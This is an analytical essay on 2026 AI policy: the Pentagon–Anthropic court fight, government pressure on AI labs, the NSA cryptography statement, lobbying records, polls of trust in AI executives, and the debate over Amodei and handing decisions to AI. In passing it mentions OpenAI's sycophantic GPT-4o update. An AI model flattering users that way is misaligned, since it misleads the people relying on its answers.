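Judge Rita Lin in California wrote that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it, which she found inconsistent with "a genuine fear" of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she also barred the administration from enforcing measures meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government.

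A month later, the D.C. Circuit held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

Much of the disagreement comes from the different definitions. The D.C. judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Before they ruled, the government had similarly told them that the two designations were distinct actions (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). Reporting only one of these rulings as "the court's verdict" gives an incomplete account of the dispute.

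The courts differed about the government's reasons. Hegseth's January instruction covered the department's AI contracts in general, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view that the contract term mattered in its own right. Lin's evidence better explains why the Pentagon went beyond cancelling a contract. Officials may have wanted the term for practical reasons and then chosen an unusually harsh response because Anthropic had defied them in public.

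Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it follows words such as "sabotage" in the statute. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

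On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing. That prediction is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

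### How rival developers acted

xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful" terms for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Altman had said he shared Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A few days later, after heavy criticism, he admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI was adding clearer wording on surveillance.

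OpenAI agreed to lawful use in general and tied many of its limits to existing laws and policies, so the Pentagon may have conceded little that it wasn't already bound to. If OpenAI did obtain the same limits as Anthropic sought, the Pentagon could presumably have accepted them from Anthropic. The full contract would largely settle whether the limits were the same, but OpenAI published only extracts, so its claim to have kept the same red lines is a company statement rather than a documented fact.

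Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. Their employers had commercial reasons to stay out of the case, since each could win the work that Anthropic lost. The industry's collective interest was different. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google, called the September ruling troubling because it widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

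Each account of the dispute helped the people who gave it. Anthropic gained a reputation for principle, and Claude went to the top of Apple's download chart that weekend. The Pentagon's version served as a warning to other suppliers not to set limits on military use. But Anthropic knew before it refused that Hegseth was threatening the designation, and it couldn't have known that the publicity would help. So its refusal is good evidence that the company meant what it said about these two uses. The refusal isn't evidence about Anthropic's conduct elsewhere, and it doesn't establish that a supplier should have the final say.

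### When a request is hard to refuse

In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

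Export-control law lets the department require a licence before a company supplies certain technology to people abroad or to foreign nationals inside the United States. Deliberate violations are crimes, and a developer whose hosted model has customers and staff from many countries may be able to comply quickly only by switching the model off. Anthropic therefore had no realistic choice in June, and outsiders cannot infer from its compliance whether it thought the models were dangerous.

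OpenAI's case is harder to interpret. It initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A request carries no penalty by itself, so OpenAI could in principle have said no. It may have agreed with officials about the risk, or it may have wanted to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received. Outsiders would see the same limited release either way, and OpenAI gains by calling it cooperation.

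A company might comply with a request it considers pointless because refusing could cost more. Suppose a two-week delay would cost $100 million. If the company refuses, it expects a 10% chance that officials will force it to withdraw the model, at a cost of $2 billion. Refusing has an expected cost of $200 million, so the company agrees to the delay. Officials don't need to make a threat if the company remembers them forcing a competitor to withdraw a model.

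The US government has several such ways to put pressure on AI developers. It buys their products, controls their exports, handles visas for their staff and decides whether to challenge agreements between them. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that its hidden scrutiny is "like a secret regulatory regime". He names no sources for this, so it is weak evidence, but the June withdrawal makes it more believable. The administration could clear up the matter by publishing its rules, but The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that it would not.

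Pressure can also turn a promise into something close to a duty. On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As with the voluntary commitments of 2023, signing required little of the companies. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. In December, when officials wanted the companies' help with a different problem, the director of national intelligence publicly reminded them of the accord.

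Signs that a company acted freely include doing more than officials asked, starting before they asked, and keeping a precaution after the pressure has gone. None of these is conclusive, but a company that resumes normal releases on the day a request expires probably complied without agreeing with it.

### The cryptography statement, line by line

The problem in December was cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Much of it depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two very large prime numbers. Quantum computers may one day reverse some of these calculations, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" methods that use different mathematics.

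On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told organisations to move to the new encryption methods immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supported the call in a joint statement (ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026)). The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). The Times report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it by December 4.

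Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on December 5. The table goes through it in order.

| What the companies wrote | What a reader learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| While testing unreleased models, they "separately found weaknesses" in some internet cryptography | Both companies have such findings | Which methods are weak, and how weak |
| The weaknesses are mathematical and "have always existed" | Ordinary software patches won't remove them | Whether anyone found them earlier |
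| They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and "aren't an immediate threat" | The replacements survive these findings | How long the public has |
| The companies consulted the government on "what to disclose and when" | Officials had a say in what the public heard | Which omissions the government wanted |
| They support a faster move to post-quantum methods | They agree with the NSA's public advice | Whether they agree with its private requests |
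| They will move their own systems in the first half of 2027, and critical ones earlier | A promise with a date | Which systems are critical |
| They test models' cryptographic abilities before release, and slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries | They have an argument against slowing down | Whether they are still looking for new attacks |
| They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods | They have become more secretive | Who still has access |
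| They are adding safeguards so that commercial and internal models won't help develop new attacks | They are limiting their own models as well as customers' | Whether their researchers are exempt |

The companies announced a faster upgrade, tighter security and new safeguards. They did not announce a pause or say they had refused one. They also did not mention a small team working with the NSA or confirm that the agency had asked for anything.

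Their defence of testing suggests that they had not accepted a complete and lasting halt, since it would be odd to call slowing research futile while agreeing to stop it indefinitely. But restricting access to the findings and limiting internal models would partly meet what the NSA reportedly wanted. A short pause that ended before December 5 would also be consistent with everything they wrote. The public evidence goes little further than VandeHei's account, which says that the administration did ask for a pause and that it is unclear whether every company complied.

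The companies wrote that "these findings" do not affect the post-quantum standards, but that claim covers only the secret weaknesses. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that earlier the same week, Anthropic had announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers called that attack impractical. The joint statement mentions Anthropic's papers only to explain that the new weaknesses are unrelated to them, so a hurried reader who had missed the earlier news might conclude that AI had found nothing against the new methods.

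The secrecy is informative. In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Publishing impressive mathematics brings prestige, so a company that withholds new findings in December probably thinks they are more dangerous, or is following officials' wishes. VandeHei's account supports the first explanation, since he writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. That is compatible with "no immediate threat" but much less reassuring.

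On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). An agency could truthfully say this even if it had asked two companies to pause one narrow line of research. A clear denial would state that nobody at the NSA had asked for such a pause, in writing or otherwise.

Everyone involved had reasons to sound calm. Cryptocurrencies had fallen sharply that week. Caputo and colleagues describe the companies' and government's statements as coordinated. The companies wanted credit for reporting the weaknesses without frightening their customers or giving up the research. The NSA wanted organisations to upgrade quickly without hinting to China where to look, and it may also have wanted to learn of any new attacks before others did. Given these interests, it isn't surprising that the statement leaves things out, but readers can't infer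 from them what was left out.

### What companies say about regulation and what they pay for

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

Altman may have changed his mind. By 2025, Chinese developers had come much closer to the American ones, and he could see how slowly governments were working. But OpenAI's lobbying had conflicted with his public position from the start. A month after the first hearing, Time published documents showing that the company had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the strictest category of the AI Act.

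Testimony about what the law should be is usually weak evidence of what a company wants, since the company gives up almost nothing by supporting a licence that Congress is unlikely to create. Its position on a specific bill that might pass is better evidence.

California's SB 1047, from 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against disasters and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue over severe harm. The governor vetoed it. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers also had to decide in 2025 whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

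| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Didn't endorse; wanted compliance with federal or EU arrangements to count | Signed |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Didn't endorse | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Didn't endorse | Refused |

Elon Musk supported SB 1047, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU code. Signing is voluntary, but companies are under pressure to do it because the AI Act's duties are binding and the code gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign and complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act, but the act still applies to Meta.

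Anthropic has the most consistent record of supporting regulation, though its support was strongest where it had least to lose. SB 53 mostly requires things Anthropic already did. SB 1047 would have gone further, and Anthropic first asked legislators to remove some of the state's power to act before any harm occurred. They accepted several of the changes it proposed, and it then gave the bill lukewarm support.

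OpenAI's usual explanation is that it wants one national law instead of fifty state laws. That preference is reasonable because developers sell the same model everywhere, but it also benefits OpenAI as long as Congress passes nothing. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. A reader can expect a company that sincerely wants a national law to support a specific federal bill that imposes real duties, preferably before asking for an exemption from state laws.

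Political donations are harder to explain away than testimony, because they help particular candidates win. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI and had raised more than $100 million by early 2026. The money was their own, not OpenAI's, but a senator weighing the company's support for regulation would still want to know about it. Meta put about $65 million into its own groups for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

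Anthropic's donation equaled only about two and a half hours of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. It probably hurt the company more politically than financially, because it funded opponents of the administration's approach in the same month as the company's confrontation with Hegseth. The donation is good evidence that Anthropic wants regulation but weaker evidence of its reasons, since the company could also benefit commercially if new rules held back smaller competitors.

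*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in that month's elections and the pro-safety groups did well. It judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although a bill would still need President Trump's signature. If Congress takes up a bill in 2027, the amendments that each company's lobbyists request will be better evidence of its position than its executives' opening statements.

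## How leaders' statements affect public trust

Most people know AI companies through their products and news about a few executives, and few will ever read the amendments the companies' lobbyists ask for. In surveys, Americans express little trust in those executives, but it is much harder to find out how much the executives' own statements contribute to this.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is whether people rely on a person or company for a given task, and trustworthiness is whether that person or company deserves it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that the goal should be to trust people who deserve it and distrust those who don't, rather than simply to increase trust. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, would have been better off trusting him less. Judging who deserves trust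 requires evidence that ordinary people can use.

O'Neill also objects to asking whether people trust someone in general. A parent might trust a teacher to teach a child to read but not to drive the school bus. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (November 2026) asked Americans this kind of general question about the leaders of major AI companies, without naming a leader or a task. Someone who trusts Sam Altman to predict what next year's models will do, but not to decide whether they are safe to release, has no good way to answer it.

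*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whose actions matter to you, even if you can't monitor them. It gives three grounds for trusting someone. Ability is skill in the relevant area. Benevolence is wanting to do the other person good for reasons other than profit. Integrity is sticking to principles that the other person finds acceptable.

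People can trust an AI executive's ability and still doubt the executive's integrity. Company leaders have forecast their own technology fairly well, which is a reason to respect their ability. OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the promised computing power is a reason to doubt the company's integrity, but not its engineers' skill.

A single statement can also raise trust in one respect and lower it in another. Dario Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. A trainee lawyer who trusts his expertise has more reason to fear for her career, and may wonder why he is building AI. She might resent him less if she thought he was exaggerating.

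### A poll of nine executives

In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published a survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34. One question, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", listed nine executives. The table gives the results for eight of them, from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026). The ninth, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, ranked between Zuckerberg and Pichai.

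| Executive | Company | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, which owns xAI | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% |

*Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the share of respondents who chose "don't trust" for five of these men: 69% for Altman, 70% for Musk, 71% for Zuckerberg, 79% for Thiel and 81% for Karp. For each man, the "trust" and "don't trust" figures add up to exactly 100%, so the pollsters probably either offered no "don't know" option or left those answers out of the percentages.

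If respondents had to choose between "trust" and "don't trust", some of the apparent distrust may be unfamiliarity. Suppose 60% of them knew who Amodei was and 40% of those trusted him. If everyone else picked "don't trust", he would score 24%, which is what he got. Suppose also that 95% had heard of Musk and 32% of those trusted him. Musk would then score higher, at about 30%, even though he was trusted by a smaller share of the people who had heard of him.

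Unfamiliarity can't explain the whole order, because Nadella is much less famous than Musk and still came first. Some people may also give a stranger the benefit of the doubt. The gaps of one or two points between Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are too small to mean anything in a sample of this size. The low scores for all nine are more reliable, though "hate", the word in Wilkins's headline, is stronger than the feeling the pollsters asked about.

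### Views of AI in other surveys

Other American surveys from 2026 show attitudes to AI itself getting worse. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, who had become more sceptical of AI's overall impact, its effect on jobs and how businesses use it. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the share who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. In the Pew Research Center's longer-running surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, with nearly all of the increase between December 2022 and August 2023.

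People elsewhere are often more positive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, reports that majorities in most of them think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, although nervousness is growing. Southeast Asians are the most optimistic. In a 2025 poll of Brazil, China, Germany, Britain and the United States by the public relations firm Edelman, 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. According to Fortune (2025), Edelman's respondents were on average twice as likely to trust "someone like me" to tell the truth about AI as they were to trust a chief executive or government leader.

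### Why polls cannot show what caused the distrust

Many people in the industry believe that its leaders' words have done damage. In April 2026, after a man threw a burning bottle at the gate of his house, Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" (quoted in *To Tell the Truth*, an essay on the business school ESCP's website). Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) describes predictions of mass job losses as "clearly influencing the bad vibes". That is plausible, but a poll can't establish it because too many other things happened at the same time.

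Pew's polling can't show how much leaders' warnings about AI added to public concern. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. During that time, executives and researchers signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But tens of millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time, teachers started finding its writing in homework, and newspapers covered all of it.

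Worry about jobs is probably the most important alternative explanation for public distrust of AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer had replaced them with AI. Research suggests the true share of jobs lost is smaller, but people who believe AI replaced a friend can dislike it regardless of what executives say.

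Data centres are another source of distrust. A Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 57% of Americans opposed building one in their community and 77% worried that AI data centres would raise electricity costs (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Older grievances matter too. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026) describes the backlash among young people as continuing a decade-long fall in trust in technology and social media firms, which began well before most people had heard of Altman or Amodei.

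The executives have given the public different messages. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that in one week in May, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican of a "real possibility" that AI would displace labour on a very large scale, while Altman called a jobs apocalypse unlikely. Amodei scored worse than Altman, as we would expect if gloomy talk lowers trust in the speaker. But Pichai, who talks about catastrophe much less than Amodei, scored only two points higher than Amodei, and respondents may have known Altman better.

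The international surveys are also evidence that executives' words alone don't explain public attitudes toward AI. American executives' warnings are reported around the world, yet attitudes in China and the United States differ widely. People abroad may hear fewer of the warnings, but their economies, governments and news media probably matter a great deal too.

### What experiments have found

A randomised experiment could partly settle how warnings from AI executives affect public trust. Researchers could show an executive's warning to half of a large group and a neutral text to the other half, then ask everyone separate questions about the executive's ability, benevolence and integrity. Nobody appears to have published such a study, or a comparable one on AI leaders' apologies or disclosures.

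*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the closest evidence about warnings. Its three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, tested the effects of headlines about AI catastrophes, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. Warnings can therefore change what people fear, at least briefly. But the experiments measured fear of the technology, not trust in the companies, and people may react differently when a warning comes from someone selling the technology.

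In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (2022), Halperin, Ho and colleagues studied 1.5 million Uber customers who had arrived late. They randomly sent some customers one of several apologies, with or without a $5 coupon, and sent others nothing. A late trip reduced a customer's later spending by 5–10%. An apology alone did little to restore that spending, but the coupon helped, and repeated apologies could be worse than none. Spending is only a rough measure of trust, and a late ride is a minor harm. Still, the result fits the theory of costly signals, because any company can send an apology, while a coupon costs it money.

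*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment closer to what AI executives face. Participants watched a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Depending on the version, she was accused of not knowing the rules or of breaking them on purpose. Apologising restored more trust than denial when she was accused of incompetence. Denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty, but if evidence of guilt emerged later, an accountant who had denied it was trusted less than one who had apologised.

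OpenAI has responded to criticism both by admitting fault and by denying it. It admitted to poor judgement, saying that launching the sycophantic GPT-4o update was the wrong call, and it flatly denied having disbanded its Preparedness team. Both responses may have been accurate, but a company with good advisers would have chosen them even if they weren't, so a response that restores trust isn't evidence that the company deserves it.

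Disclosing an interest doesn't reliably protect listeners. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their interest, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The students allowed for some of the bias, but not enough, and guessed less accurately than students who had heard no disclosure. Similarly, an executive who discloses that they run an AI company gives listeners useful information, but doesn't tell them how much to discount the executive's claims.

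### Why people use products they distrust

Distrust has not stopped people from using AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of American adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Pan (2026) reports in *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds* that more than half of Americans aged 14 to 29 use generative AI at least weekly, even as their distrust and resentment grow. YouGov found in December 2025 that more exposure had not produced more trust.

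The 1995 definition of trust explains much of this, because most uses of a chatbot involve very little vulnerability. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis can check the answer in a textbook, and loses little if it is wrong. She has no way to check whether OpenAI will hold back a dangerous model, but giving up ChatGPT wouldn't protect her from that model, so she gains nothing by basing that choice on her opinion of Altman.

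Some AI use isn't voluntary. NORC found that the share of adults who used AI every day for work rose from 15% to 23% over the same months, and some of them had employers who expected it. Students and job applicants may also feel that they would be at a disadvantage if they were the only ones not using it. A company's number of users is therefore not proof of public trust.

Distrust may have more effect where mistakes do more harm. Edelman's respondents said by an average margin of 5.5 to 1 that they would be comfortable letting AI agents help with matters such as money and health care if they trusted the technology. That result is unsurprising because the question assumed trust, but it suggests that companies hoping to sell such agents could benefit from deserving it. People who distrust AI companies can also support regulation. In the CNBC poll, 40% wanted the federal government to set rules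 for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and only 8% wanted no regulation.

### Whether Amodei wants AI in charge

A dispute in November 2026 was about what Amodei had said on letting AI make decisions. The most quoted remark came from a February interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. They were discussing courts, where the law requires human judges and jurors even if a machine might decide better. In the transcript, published as StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026), Amodei replied that "in many cases we do want to stay in charge", even in some where humans make worse decisions on average. He then made an exception for "life critical, safety critical cases", where "we really want to turn it over". He had said earlier in the interview that AI should not replace judges.

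Two of Amodei's older remarks also came up. In November 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans and other AIs. In an essay published that year, he mentioned one possible future economy in which AI distributes resources to people according to judgements derived from human values.

A fair reader would have concluded from these remarks that Amodei wanted AI to take over some decisions in which errors kill people, and wanted humans to keep many others. Amodei did not specify how far "life critical" extends, and the term covers both braking a car and firing a missile. The remark about research was a forecast, so it does not show that he wanted the outcome.

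On November 18, Amodei's rival Altman followed by calling handing control to AI a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Four days later, another rival, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Neither named Anthropic. Their remarks showed what they opposed, or wanted the public to think they opposed, but were no evidence that anyone at Anthropic supported handing control to AI.

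*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on November 25, presented these remarks as part of a growing revolt against a "common view inside Anthropic". According to unnamed sources, the view was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Further down, the article attributes this view to "some employees", among whom a consensus had developed. That is a much smaller claim, because at a company with more than 5,000 staff, a few dozen people who agreed with each other would make it true.

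The headline's phrase "surrendering human free will" reflected the critics' argument that giving up some decisions would put humanity on a slippery slope. It did not come from any of the Amodei remarks in the article. Mills did include Amodei's comment about staying in charge and a spokesperson's reply that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. She also cited a product slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but one slide from several years ago is weak evidence of what a company believes now.

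Dean Ball is one of the few people Mills quoted by name on how common the view is. He works for OpenAI, where he leads a team that studies how to preserve individual rights and agency (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). He told her that the view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, and that some people who hold it think it is good and others don't. He has an obvious interest in the first point, but the second is a useful caution, because some of the employees may have been predicting a handover rather than recommending one.

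The report gave readers some reason to think that a number of Anthropic employees favour giving AI real authority one day. It did not show how many, and it added little to what readers already knew about Amodei.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used a week earlier. He was more favourable to letting AI finish particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but said his view of these was mixed. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), he also said that nobody who had read his essays and interviews carefully could reasonably think he held the opposite view.

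Amodei's denial is a fair answer to the headline, but less so to the rest of the article. A reader should now drop the idea that he favours government by AI, unless better evidence turns up, because he has rejected it plainly, in words people can quote back at him. But "We really want to turn it over" was his own phrase, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that he did not address his earlier remarks. The Straits Times piece also quotes his 2024 prediction without mentioning that he was talking about research, which makes it sound like a forecast about society as a whole. His denial also concerns only his own beliefs, so it cannot refute a claim about his employees.

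Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeat slogans about human control while selling the same kind of automation as everyone else. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, a competitor, agreed with him about the slogans. Castro notes how closely Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's. But Amodei also had a commercial interest in ending the argument. On the day he replied, Anthropic's shares fell below the price at which it had sold them a week earlier (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

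Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report, which it said "speaks for itself" and covered Anthropic's response at length. This reply added no evidence, so it shouldn't have changed anyone's mind much. Axios and Amodei could both be right, because he can oppose government by AI while some of his staff look forward to it.

It is unclear whether Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks will hold in practice. An AI system that decides one claim for disability benefits is doing a task, but if it decides every claim and no official can follow its reasoning, it is setting policy, even though nobody voted to let it govern. Amodei named one area where limits may be necessary, the use of AI to build more powerful AI, and wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He did not say how much autonomy would be too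 much. In September, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, but that figure doesn't show how many of the decisions about what to build were still made by people.
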